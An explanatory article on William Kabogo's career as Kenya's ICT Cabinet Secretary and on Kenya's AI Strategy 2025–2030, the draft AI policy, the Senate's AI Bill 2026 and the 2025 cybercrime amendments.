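# William Kabogo and Kenya's National AI Strategy 2025–2030

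## Who is William Kabogo, and what does Kenya's AI strategy commit the country to?

William Kabogo Gitau (born 1961) is a Kenyan politician who has been the country's Cabinet Secretary (CS) for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy since 17 January 2025. Cabinet Secretaries head ministries but do not sit in Parliament. The President nominates them and Parliament approves them. Ten weeks after taking office, Kabogo launched the Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030, the country's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The strategy sets goals for computing infrastructure, data, research, skills and regulation, but does not have the force of law.

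### Career

Kabogo, who has a degree in commerce, was elected to Parliament as the member for Juja in 2002. He had sought the nomination of KANU, then the ruling party, but failed to get it and ran for a little-known party, Sisi Kwa Sisi. He lost the seat to George Thuo in 2007, challenged the result in court and won it back in a by-election in 2010. In 2013 he became the first governor of Kiambu County. He lost the Jubilee Party's nomination to Ferdinand Waititu in 2017, then ran as an independent and lost the election. He leads the Tujibebe Wakenya Party.

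President William Ruto nominated Kabogo to head the ICT ministry on 19 December 2024. Eliud Owalo was minister from 2022 to 2024. Margaret Ndung'u succeeded him, and Musalia Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary, took over as acting minister in December 2024. Olale (2025) reported in *Kabogo officially assumes ICT docket, urges responsible use of social media* that Mudavadi handed the ministry to Kabogo, although some accounts give Owalo as Kabogo's predecessor. Capital FM, a Nairobi broadcaster, still named Kabogo as Cabinet Secretary on 21 August 2026.

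At his parliamentary vetting on 14 January 2025, Kabogo based his case for the post on his record in Kiambu. He told MPs that he had digitised the county's revenue collection and that annual revenue had risen from Sh800 million to Sh2.7 billion, according to Wanjala (2025), in *Kabogo*. The claim that digitisation caused the increase is his own. He answered the objection that he had no background in computer science by saying he had long been familiar with technology, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Why I'm fit for the role at ICT and Digital Economy docket*.

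On AI, he talked mostly about misuse. The Eastleigh Voice's *ICT CS nominee Kabogo vows to introduce laws* reports that he intended to introduce new laws and restrictions against AI misuse and cyberattacks. He also promised to talk to young Kenyans about responsible use, after some of them had made AI images of political leaders in coffins (Citizen Digital, *‘How would you feel if your father is put in a coffin?’*, 2025). He said his first task would be to regulate social media. By late March, he was describing AI mainly as an industry Kenya should build.

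### Who decides on AI in Kenya

Kenya has no AI regulator, and several offices share responsibility for AI. The ICT ministry writes national policy and strategy. Parliament makes the law. A Cabinet Secretary has no seat there, so a sitting member has to introduce any bill the ministry drafts. The Communications Authority regulates telecoms operators and broadcasters. Philip Thigo, the Special Envoy on Technology, speaks for Kenya on AI, especially abroad. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) enforces the Data Protection Act of 2019, which governs how companies and public bodies collect, use, store and share personal information.

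That Act is the closest Kenya has to an AI law. It regulates automated decision-making, such as a lender's use of software to reject loan applicants. In July 2026 the ODPC issued draft guidance that would apply the Act at every stage of an AI system's life. But the Act is about personal data, and Capital FM points to problems beyond that: safety, accountability and harmful synthetic content such as deepfakes.

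The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) acknowledges that the regulatory environment is fragmented, with "multiple bodies working independently without a unified approach". The follow-up *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) repeats the same words.

The drafters' own stakeholder map may not have helped. It lists developers, researchers and investors among those who must be involved. It rates regulators, including the ODPC, as high in influence but low in interest, and recommends keeping them informed. Its list of regulators omits the Communications Authority.

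### How the strategy came about

Most of the drafting was finished before Kabogo took office. Work began in April 2024, while Owalo was minister, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Three workshops settled the vision and main topics, and participants elected a smaller working group, which met six times. The drafters interviewed officials and development partners, ran focus groups with industry, academia and civil society, and held town hall meetings at innovation hubs in the counties. An online survey received responses from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. Two workshops, one for the public sector and one for people working in AI, validated the result.

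The Government of Kenya's *Kenya National AI Strategy Draft for Public Validation* (2025) already had its goals, flagship projects, performance indicators and priority uses of AI by January 2025, when Kabogo took office. Its first sentence presents Kenya as "the leading AI hub for model innovation"; the final version narrows this to "Africa's leading" hub. In the acknowledgments, John Tanui, the Principal Secretary (the senior official) for ICT, thanks the Cabinet Secretary for "her support", presumably meaning Ndung'u, an earlier minister. Kabogo signed the foreword. He inherited a nearly finished text, so his own contribution lies in the launch, the promises he made there and his ministry's work since.

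The European Union and Germany's development ministry (BMZ) paid for work on the strategy through GIZ, the German development agency. GIZ's FAIR Forward programme gave technical advice throughout, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office also supported the work. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data ran the project, with Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi as lead consultant.

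The list of names at the back of the strategy shows that four of the working group's 24 members came from GIZ, three from the ministry, two from Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, and one from Microsoft. But the ministry held seven of the eight seats on the steering committee. The foreign participation fits a little awkwardly with the plan's main theme of self-reliance, and the strategy itself lists dependence on international funders among the weaknesses of Kenyan AI.

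### The launch and the case for creating AI

More than 500 people attended the launch in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, where Kabogo said Kenya would "not just be a consumer of AI, but also a creator". He calls Kenyans "architects of our digital destiny" in *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, an account published by his own Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, reported that Kabogo acknowledged AI would automate some work but expected it to create jobs too, and that he suggested bringing university students who had studied AI into the public service.

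He also promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months. The strategy he was launching, however, puts a "soft" framework of guidance first, with an AI Act to follow only "as AI matures in Kenya".

The strategy explains more fully than the speech why Kenya wants to be a creator of AI. Systems built elsewhere may not suit Kenyan languages, values and conditions. Foreign data centres process and store much of the data about Kenyans, which leaves the country with little control over it. Many Kenyans who work in AI are stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation, which involves labelling the examples that models learn from. Kenya therefore supplies labour and data to an industry whose profits arise elsewhere.

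Kenya may not be able to change this, and most of the evidence for that doubt comes from the same document. It reports a huge shortage of people who can design and train models. Only a quarter of university graduates complete a course in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A few suppliers in rich countries control the specialised chips, and export controls or high prices could prevent Kenya from getting them.

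Kenya's National AI Strategy 2025–2030 gives priority to small models and models that run on local devices, trained on Kenyan data for Kenyan problems. The first uses under consideration include a maternal health chatbot in local dialects, tutoring systems, and audio farming advice in local languages. A country with modest computing power could build such models, which makes the strategy more plausible than its talk of global leadership in model development suggests.

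### What the strategy contains

The strategy has seven themes. Three are "pillars" (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four are "enablers" (talent, governance, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion). Each theme has a goal, flagship projects and indicators for measuring progress.

| Theme | Main projects | Figures and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Broadband and 5G; data centres fit for AI; a semiconductor factory; more green power | Three data centres and the factory within five years; two public-private projects in the same period |
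| Data | A national data policy; a Data Governance Office in the ministry; stronger rules on keeping data in Kenya; local data labs | None |
| Research and innovation | Centres of excellence; an AI Innovators Programme; preference for Kenyan AI in public procurement | Cloud credits and tools for 500 start-ups |
| Talent | AI in school curricula; common courses in tertiary education; work visas that favour AI specialists | None |
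| Governance | A national AI policy; a cybersecurity policy; an AI risk and safety institute; regulatory sandboxes | None |
| Investment | A national innovation fund; special economic zones for AI | Training for at least 1,000 investors; publicity for at least 50 start-ups |
| Ethics, equity and inclusion | Compulsory ethical impact assessments for public-sector AI; a complaints channel; a public awareness campaign | None |

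(A regulatory sandbox lets firms test new products under a regulator's supervision before general release.)

Apart from these figures and a 100 per cent pass rate on cybersecurity audits, the indicators in the third column are mostly counts and percentages with no baseline or target, such as the number of operational AI start-ups or of people with "deep AI skills". One new start-up would therefore count as progress. The tables also have no column for cost or for the office responsible, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a particular project.

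The semiconductor factory is the least credible item on the list, although it has a deadline. Chip-making needs large and very steady supplies of power and water, and the strategy describes Kenya's supplies of both as inconsistent. The three data centres are a more ordinary undertaking, since the country already has several.

The risks the Government of Kenya lists are mostly social and economic. The first is job losses, especially in manufacturing, agriculture and services, followed by a widening gap between people with and without digital access, loss of control over personal data, and bias and discrimination. The strategy also covers surveillance, automated cyberattacks, disinformation and deepfakes, the emigration of skilled workers, and the energy that data centres use.

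The list does not include advanced AI as a distinct source of danger. The strategy defines generative AI and large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but treats them largely as tools to adopt or build. It has no separate provisions for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and it does not discuss loss of human control over AI systems or their use in making weapons. The closest provision is the planned risk and safety institute, which the strategy mentions in a single line without a date, budget or mandate. The *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* adds that the institute would lead research, oversight and training in AI safety. It also recommends "Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services" for 2026–2027, which would be Kenya's first rules aimed at generative AI.

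One could defend the omission, since Kenya trains no frontier models and the people the drafters consulted worried about jobs, privacy and fairness. But some of them also asked for a definition of AI safety suited to the Global South, which the strategy does not include. Kenya also has an interest in how other people's models fail, because it expects to run its public services on them.

### The money

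The published strategy does not include a total cost. The commonly cited figure of at least Sh152 billion by 2030, with half for digital infrastructure, comes from reports of the launch. Owili and Aoko report in *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan* that Kabogo said a government team would help key sectors adopt AI at that cost.

Sh152 billion over five years averages about Sh30 billion a year. The infrastructure half, Sh76 billion or roughly Sh15 billion a year, would have to cover the broadband programme, three data centres and a chip factory. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the total at about $1.18 billion, which makes the infrastructure half about $590 million. By comparison, the strategy cites a single private commitment of $1 billion, by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, for a digital package in Kenya that includes green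 infrastructure.

The Sh152 billion figure is an estimate of the funding needed, but some writers have mistaken it for a budget. CIPIT's *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, for example, says the government is "allocating" the money and is fully committed financially. Capital FM found no dedicated allocation for the strategy in the 2026/27 national budget, the second since the launch.

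The state may still be funding the strategy's aims, because spending on fibre cables and training can sit under other budget headings. The Eastleigh Voice reported Sh12.7 billion for the government's connectivity programme, the "digital superhighway", in 2025/26, when the Treasury trimmed the ICT budget. Even if all of that counted towards the strategy, it would cover only about two-fifths of the average annual requirement.

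Two weeks after the strategy's launch, Kabogo met the Treasury's Cabinet Secretary, John Mbadi, and discussed funding for key ICT projects, according to the National Treasury's *Courtesy call meeting with the Cabinet Secretary*. For the longer term, the strategy proposes tax breaks, pension fund investment, public-private partnerships and an innovation fund that would draw on the National Research Fund. All of these depend on decisions made outside the ICT ministry, by the Treasury or investors.

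### Outside assessments and progress so far

The most pointed academic criticism of the strategy comes from Muchiri (2025) of the University of Cape Town, in *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*. Muchiri approves of its vision, guiding principles, choice of priority sectors and public consultation, but criticises its approach to indigenous communities. She argues that it treats local communities as sources of data, validators of systems and passive consumers, even though they create and look after knowledge that AI developers need, especially languages. She also objects that it recognises only intellectual property law and overlooks the communal rules for sharing knowledge in customary law.

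The strategy partly addresses this point, since it has a principle on preserving culture and records focus groups' requests to include indigenous knowledge. But none of its flagship projects gives a community a say over data in its own language, so Muchiri seems to be right in substance. The later *Roadmap* does not fix this, because its passage on data property rights covers personal, enterprise and public data but has no category for communal data.

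CIPIT's assessment is much more favourable. It praises the strategy's attention to local context and its fit with the African Union's continental AI strategy, and it counts Kenya as the sixteenth African country with a national AI strategy. This praise carries somewhat less weight because Florence Ogonjo, who wrote the assessment, sat on the working group, and CIPIT's director, Melissa Omino, was the project's legal expert. In a later piece, CIPIT is somewhat less favourable and describes the challenge as "disciplined execution".

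The People Daily opinion article *Kabogo not right person to foster cutting-edge policies* also questions Kabogo's suitability, faulting him for lacking technical training and for putting social media regulation ahead of technological progress. It adds that the small budget increases for innovation have gone to older infrastructure projects rather than young people's start-ups.

The planned actions that are furthest along are documents. The *Roadmap* lists a 2025 National Data Governance Policy and a revised cybersecurity strategy for 2025–2029 as existing policy. The ministry released its draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies for public comment in 2026. The *Roadmap*, itself a product of the strategy, reorganizes the seven themes into five priority actions, including a national dataset and large language model.

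The government has also made progress on training. CIPIT reports that it announced a project to teach AI skills to 100,000 public servants, set up a board to run it, and had validated a training blueprint by August 2025. The regional skills centre behind the project, a joint venture with the United Nations Development Programme, opened shortly before the strategy's launch. The 100,000 is a target, and the result would be the number of officials who have finished the training.

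The *Roadmap* lists the larger undertakings (the safety institute, the sandboxes and a dedicated AI Act) as still to be established. Kenya's contact point at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks national AI policies, registered the strategy there in April 2026. The OECD entry, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), records that a monitoring mechanism exists and that an evaluation is planned but has not yet taken place.

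## How does the ministry want AI regulated, and what is before Parliament?

At the strategy's launch in March 2025, Kabogo promised an AI bill within four months, by late July. He expected the bill to provide a framework for funding as well as regulation, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*, which mentioned the promise in 2026.

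No ministry bill appears to have followed. CIPIT's review of Kenya's attempts to legislate on AI lists a Robotics and AI Society Bill that made no progress, a 2025 motion by the MP Marianne Kitany calling for a regulatory framework, and a senator's 2026 bill. When the ministry published a draft AI policy in July 2026, a year after Kabogo's deadline, it was still planning an AI law.

The delay brought the ministry back into line with its own strategy, which puts guidance before legislation. It also left room for others to legislate first, and in February Karen Nyamu, a senator from President Ruto's party, published the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. Kenya has since had two separate plans for regulating AI.

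### The ministry's draft policy

The ministry started work on the policy in November 2025 and planned to finish it by June 2026, according to Chepkorir (2026), in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*. The news site iAfrica reports that a technical committee was assigned to develop it, with support from the British High Commission. The lead partner was the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a forum for people in government, business and civil society who work on technology policy. The draft came out a month after the final version was due, and the public could comment on it from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*.

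The draft would divide oversight among several new bodies. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* lists a national steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat inside the ministry and technical working groups. Ogada (2026) reported in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* that the council would coordinate AI development across ministries, regulators, universities and companies. A Kenya AI Safety Institute would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before wide release. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* adds that the institute would track incidents and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

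It is less clear how independent the new bodies would be. CIPESA, a group that works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa, raised this in its submission to the ministry, asking that the council have explicit powers to audit systems, obtain information, enforce the rules and report directly to Parliament (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). It also wants civil society to have a seat on the steering committee. Reporting directly to Parliament seems reasonable, because the council would oversee government uses of AI while a ministry office handled its paperwork.

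The draft sorts AI systems by risk and would place lighter duties on those that pose less risk. High-risk systems would need impact assessments, independent audits, and more documentation, testing and monitoring. A human would have to stay involved in high-risk decisions about people's legal rights, health or public benefits.

People would also have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and they could ask for a review of important decisions. Techpoint Africa notes that, under the draft, disclosure does not replace explanation, human review or redress. The distinction is useful because a borrower who learns that software rejected her application still does not know why, or how to get the decision changed.

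Issaias and Khaoma, of the law firm Bowmans, explain that the rules would apply to foreign providers whose systems people in Kenya use or rely on, and to systems with "direct and foreseeable effects" in the country. A company might therefore be covered even if it never aimed its product at Kenya. The draft would let Kenya recognise compliance with equivalent foreign rules, but the Cabinet Secretary would decide which rules are equivalent, and the criteria do not exist yet.

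Issaias and Khaoma stress that the draft creates no legal obligations of its own, and it leaves liability between developers, suppliers and users to later legislation. The duty-of-care standards for data annotators and content moderators, which Techpoint Africa describes as "binding", would need an Act or regulations to become binding.

In his reported remarks on the draft, Kabogo told Kenyans that their comments would influence how the country governs AI, and described the choice as whether "to simply adopt innovation or to shape its future", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Ogada reported that Kabogo also said the policy would balance innovation with public protection. These general remarks continue his theme from the launch but do not specify which of the proposed safeguards he considers essential.

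### The AI Bill 2026

Nyamu published her bill on 19 February 2026, and it had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April. Its main proposal is an independent AI Commissioner. According to the official summary, Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the Public Service Commission would interview applicants and send three names to the President, who would nominate one for Parliament's approval. The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once, and could inspect premises and systems, demand information, investigate complaints and impose fines.

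The Commissioner would place AI systems in four classes:

- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that pose severe threats. Using one would be an offence, apart from exceptions in the regulations.
- **High risk:** systems in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
- **Limited risk:** systems with moderate risks.
- **Minimal risk:** systems with negligible risks.

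The heaviest duties would fall on providers and deployers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Both would have to assess a system's risks and its effects on human rights before deployment.

The bill requires consent and labelling for synthetic media (images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered) that reproduces someone's likeness or voice, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework* (2026). Distributing such content without the person's explicit consent would be a crime if it causes, or is likely to cause, harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy. Some deepfakes may already fall under Kenya's cybercrime offences.

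The maximum penalty is a fine of Sh5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both, for offences including harmful synthetic media and deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment. Failing to make the required disclosures, breaching the ethical guidelines in a way that harms people, or obstructing the Commissioner carries a fine of up to Sh1 million, up to six months in prison, or both. Company directors would be personally guilty if they knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence to ensure compliance.

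Although the bill is not the ministry's, it would give the ICT Cabinet Secretary a great deal of power. In consultation with the Commissioner, he would write the regulations on classifying AI systems, conducting assessments, running regulatory sandboxes and making appeals. He would present the Commissioner's budget estimates to the National Assembly and review the whole Act every three years. The President could remove the Commissioner on the Cabinet Secretary's recommendation, on grounds such as incompetence or gross misconduct.

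Opinions differ on how much this weakens the Commissioner. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a University of Nairobi legal analysis, Latif (2026) calls the independent office the bill's most important structural contribution and says it has real insulation from political interference. The law firm Oraro thinks the removal clause, if it works as intended, protects the Commissioner from arbitrary dismissal, because the Public Service Commission investigates complaints and the Commissioner can answer them. But the minister writes the definition of "high-risk", so the Commissioner is only partly independent even if the post is secure.

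Under the rules on synthetic media, the Cabinet Secretary would also write the exceptions for legitimate uses of image manipulation, which would presumably determine how much political satire is lawful. At his vetting, Kabogo objected to the AI images of leaders in coffins.

The ministry appears to have made no public submission on the bill. It promises a separate AI Governance Act in its draft AI policy, but CIPESA pointed out that the policy does not mention that a similar bill is already before the Senate. The ministry comes closest to giving a view in its draft data governance policy of May 2026. CIPIT summarises that policy as cautioning against standalone laws without an umbrella framework, and Nyamu's bill could well be one.

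### How the bill would apply to a lender

Suppose a company makes small loans by mobile phone and uses AI to decide who gets one and at what price. Such companies are already common in Kenya. Latif describes scoring systems that draw on a customer's behaviour, transaction history, social network and phone data. A lender that built its own system would be both provider and deployer, and one that bought the system would be a deployer. Its duties would depend heavily on the risk class:

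| | If the system is high-risk | If it is limited or minimal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Risk and human rights impact assessments, with measures to reduce the harms found | No equivalent duty |
| Records | Data inputs, training data, outputs and performance figures, kept for at least five years | No equivalent duty |
| Information for borrowers | The system's purpose and limits, how far it is automated, and steps against bias | The same |
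| After a refusal | Reasoning that the lender can trace and explain; human intervention and a chance to contest | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Supervision | Annual compliance reports; entry in a public register | Neither |

If the lender expected the system to affect jobs, for example by replacing loan officers, it would also have to assess that effect and take steps such as retraining staff, whatever the system's risk class.

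The bill defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or the welfare of society, "as prescribed by regulations". The official summary lists finance as a critical sector, so its readers would probably expect a credit-scoring system to be high-risk, but the bill's definition is less clear. If classification depends on the sector, every AI tool in a bank could be high-risk, including a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours. If it depends on the severity of the harm, a lender could argue that refusing someone a Sh500 loan is not a significant risk. Latif concludes that nobody can know whether a credit-scoring system qualifies until the regulations exist.

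The regulations would also set the form and timing of the assessments, the fees and the procedure for appeals, so a company such as the lender could not estimate the cost of compliance from the bill alone.

Even a high-risk classification would leave the borrower with limited remedies. Latif gives the example of a system that scores someone badly because of their postal address, which in Nairobi correlates with race and income. The borrower could demand an explanation, but the bill creates no right to sue for damages, so enforcement would depend on the Commissioner. If the lender had built its system on a large foreign model, only the lender would have duties under the bill, not the model's developer. Latif considers the lack of rules for these foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build, the bill's most significant structural gap. Unlike the bill, the ministry's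 draft would cover foreign model providers, although Kenya might struggle to enforce rules against companies with no office or assets in the country.

### Overlapping regulators

The same lender would answer to three authorities. The Central Bank regulates digital lenders, but its 2022 rules do not cover how their algorithms reach decisions, according to Latif. The ODPC already oversees the lender's use of customers' personal data. The bill would add the AI Commissioner, who could delegate powers to existing regulators, but the bill has no procedure for sharing cases or resolving conflicts with them. Its advisory committee also has no seat for a financial regulator, which is a strange omission given how widely Kenyan lenders use AI.

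The ODPC issued draft guidance in July 2026 without waiting for either plan. According to Capital FM, the guidance covers the collection and use of personal data in AI systems, security, accountability and data breaches. The concerns it identifies are profiling, bias, discrimination and the difficulty of understanding how some systems reach decisions. The guidance may affect the lender sooner than the other new texts, because it interprets an Act already in force.

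However, guidance cannot fix the Data Protection Act itself. The Act requires organisations to collect data for a specified purpose, but developers often train AI on data that people gave for different purposes. Latif argues that the AI bill only tells companies to comply with the Act and does not close this gap.

Vellum's *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026* reports that the draft proposes another body, the National Data Governance and Emerging Technologies Council. Its name and subject overlap with those of the council in the draft AI policy. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence to steer the strategy and coordinate policy across government. CIPIT welcomes the committee as a way to resolve disputes over mandates and resources. The committee could do so within government, but it has no authority over what Parliament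 enacts.

Daniel Omwoyo, an IT expert, told Capital FM that companies want to know which systems will be considered high-risk and how a new oversight body would work with the ODPC. They would also prefer coordinated sandboxes to several separate approval processes. South Korea, whose AI law took effect in January 2026, did not create a separate AI regulator. According to Latif, the prime minister's office coordinates policy there and the science ministry leads.

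The Commissioner's office would have to assess AI across the economy, run sandboxes and investigate complaints, with funds from the National Assembly, donations and income from its own work. Latif considers this funding entirely inadequate. Several underfunded regulators might protect borrowers less well than one that could afford technical staff.

### The dispute over timing

Most of the bill's critics accept that Kenya needs AI rules but think this bill came too early. CIPIT argues that Kenya should have finished a national policy first, as a foundation for the law. It also says the bill lacks clear criteria for its risk classes and gives too little detail about the purpose of its sandboxes, and it asks whether the existing data protection office could do the Commissioner's job. Bowmans questions the breadth of the Commissioner's powers and objects to imposing costs on low-risk applications.

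KICTANet doubts that enough people had a say in drafting the bill and argued that "we should not rush to pass it in its current form" (Capital FM). KICTANet is not neutral about whether the bill or the rival policy should come first, because it is the ministry's lead partner on the policy, but its complaint about consultation still deserves attention. The Senate took written comments until 5 May (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*), about a month after the first reading. The ministry's own comment window lasted only two weeks.

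Nyamu answers that AI is already causing harm. "We can't be consumers of AI without regulating it", she told The Standard, adding that Kenyans were accepting fake information as true and that AI could replace human jobs. Risper Onyango, a data protection expert, replied in the same report that different sectors use AI differently and that one document cannot cover them all. Onyango's point is stronger against a single detailed code than against Nyamu's bill, which leaves most of the detail to regulations that could differ by sector.

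John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro also called for urgent action in a petition to the High Court at Kerugoya. They argued that the state was violating the constitution by allowing high-risk AI without adequate safeguards, and they named credit scoring among the uses that threatened people's rights. They asked the court to make the government publish a draft AI policy framework, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*. They also sought a temporary order to stop the ICT Cabinet Secretary and Principal Secretary from deploying or authorising AI systems, according to Walter's (2026) *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*.

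Justice Edward Muriithi agreed that the case was urgent but refused the temporary order because he considered it too wide-reaching to grant before hearing the other side. He set a hearing for 19 February 2026, which was also the day Nyamu published her bill. Some accounts date his decision to 6 February and leave out the refusal, while Nairobi Leo (2026) dates it to Thursday 5 February. The judge did not restrict high-risk AI or find its use unlawful. The ministry has since published the kind of draft the petitioners wanted, but it had started work on the draft before they went to court.

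The Senate's committee on information and communication technology agreed with the critics and rejected the bill in October 2026, finding its penalties too harsh and its compliance rules too heavy for a young industry, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). The article also mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, neither of which appears in Parliament's summary. The committee's concern does not depend on these provisions, because a Sh5 million fine that a bank could easily pay might close a start-up, and the prospect of prison could deter founders of companies of any size.

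Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, arguing that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. The recommendation goes to the full Senate and does not by itself end the bill. In August, Mzalendo's bill tracker entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), listed the bill as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote.

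If senators follow the committee, the ministry's route will be the main one left. The argument for waiting is reasonable, since a finished policy could settle which body does what before Parliament creates another regulator. But it depends on the policy arriving soon and a law following, and the ministry has already missed its deadlines for both. Once the policy is final, the ministry still has to draft its Act and find a sitting member to introduce it, and a general election is due in August 2027.

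## What part has Kabogo played in the dispute over online content and the 2025 cybercrime amendments?

The Kenyan cybercrime offences that can apply to AI-generated content come from the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, which covers phishing, cyber harassment and, until recently, false information. It also sets out the functions of the National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee (NC4), a government body. Parliament widened the Act in October 2025. An MP had proposed the amendments before Kabogo took office, but Kabogo repeatedly defended them after the President signed them. In July 2026 the High Court struck down the two most disputed provisions, one of which let NC4 have websites blocked without going to court.

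### Social media and the 2025 protests

Kabogo became minister during a row over AI-generated images of President Ruto in a coffin. Several people who had shared such images had disappeared. *Why Kenya is cracking down on viral AI-generated content* (Wasike, 2025) names two of them, the cartoonist Gideon Kibet and 24-year-old Billy Mwangi, whose captors later released them without explanation. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights had counted 82 abductions since June 2024, and at least 29 people were still missing in January 2025. The authorities denied involvement.

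On 10 January 2025 the Interior Cabinet Secretary, Kipchumba Murkomen, threatened to charge people who used social media to threaten leaders (Muia, 2025, *Murkomen on viral AI images*). At his vetting four days later, Kabogo was milder and promised dialogue, but he also suggested banning people who abused social media and said he would direct the Communications Authority to work out how to regulate the platforms (Muia, *Kabogo vows to regulate social media*). He named the 2018 Act as the existing remedy and called for it to be better enforced and regularly reviewed (Kenyans.co.ke, 2025, *Kabogo Reveals How He Will Deal With Kenyans Sharing Coffin Photos*).

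His position on shutting down social media shifted over the next two weeks. On 20 January he said, "We don't want to think about switching off people because the capacity is there" (Juma, 2025, *‘Capacity to switch off is there’*). A week later he told Citizen TV that switching off social media was "not on the table at all" (Oruta, 2025, *CS Kabogo refutes plans to switch off social media*). The next day he said the government would do it in a national security emergency, and cited the use of radio in the Rwandan genocide (Viral Tea, 2025, *One Instance Govt Can Shut Down Social Media*). These remarks can be reconciled if he meant that the government had no current plan but was keeping the option open, though that leaves unclear who would decide that an emergency had begun.

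On 25 June 2025, as Kenyans marked the anniversary of the deadly 2024 anti-tax protests with new demonstrations, the authorities banned live coverage and shut down at least three broadcasters, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Live coverage of protests banned in Kenya, at least 2 journalists injured* (2025). Kabogo defended the ban on 5 July. He said live coverage had run until about 2 pm, "when the violence became too much", and that the state had to protect children watching at home (K24 Digital, *Kabogo defends live TV ban, says govt acted to protect children*, 2025). The Media Council of Kenya called the order an "unwarranted overreach", and the High Court later nullified it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *MCK condemns Communications Authority's broadcast ban*.

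The messaging app Telegram was also blocked that afternoon. *Kenya blocked Telegram amid anti-government protests* (Yachmeneva and Xynou, 2025) reports that its web service became inaccessible at 14:50 local time on at least three networks, two of them associated with Safaricom. The measurements do not identify who ordered the block. Kabogo's argument about children watching television does not explain the block, which came almost four months before Parliament's new blocking power became law.

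### What the amendments changed

Aden Daudi Mohamed, the MP for Wajir East, proposed the bill. According to Kapiyo (2024), the National Assembly published it as a private member's bill on 9 August 2024. That was five months before Kabogo's appointment. Ruto signed it on 15 October 2025, and it took effect on 4 November.

Section 6(1)(ja) is the most disputed paragraph of the final text, Parliament of Kenya's *The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025). It gave the NC4 committee, not Kabogo as Cabinet Secretary, the power to issue a directive "to render the website or application inaccessible" where "it is proved" that the site or app promoted unlawful activities, sexual content involving a minor, terrorism, or "religious extremism and cultism". The paragraph did not specify who had to prove this, to whom, or to what standard, and it did not require a court's approval.

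Another new provision, section 46A, covers the same kinds of content but involves a court. After a conviction, a judge can order the offender to remove material or close a website. An authorised person who believes someone is using a site for these purposes can also ask a court for such an order before anyone is convicted. Officials could therefore get much the same result without a judge by using the first provision.

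The amendments also widened the offence of cyber harassment. Section 27 already covered communications that detrimentally affect a person, and Parliament added those "likely to cause that other person to commit suicide". The maximum penalty is still a fine of Sh20 million (about $155,000), ten years in prison, or both. The phishing offence now also covers emails and phone calls meant to trick people into revealing personal information. It carries a fine of up to Sh300,000, up to three years in prison, or both.

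### Kabogo's case for the law

Kabogo made his fullest defence of the amendments on Inooro FM on 28 October 2025, two weeks after they were signed. *Kabogo defends Cybercrime Law, blames online uproar on misinformation* (Ndungu, 2025) reports him saying that cyberbullying had driven people to suicide and that police had turned victims away because the law was unclear. "This law protects Kenyans, not the government", he said. He also cited an estimated two million cyberattacks a day, but that figure has little bearing on the amendments, which mostly concern content.

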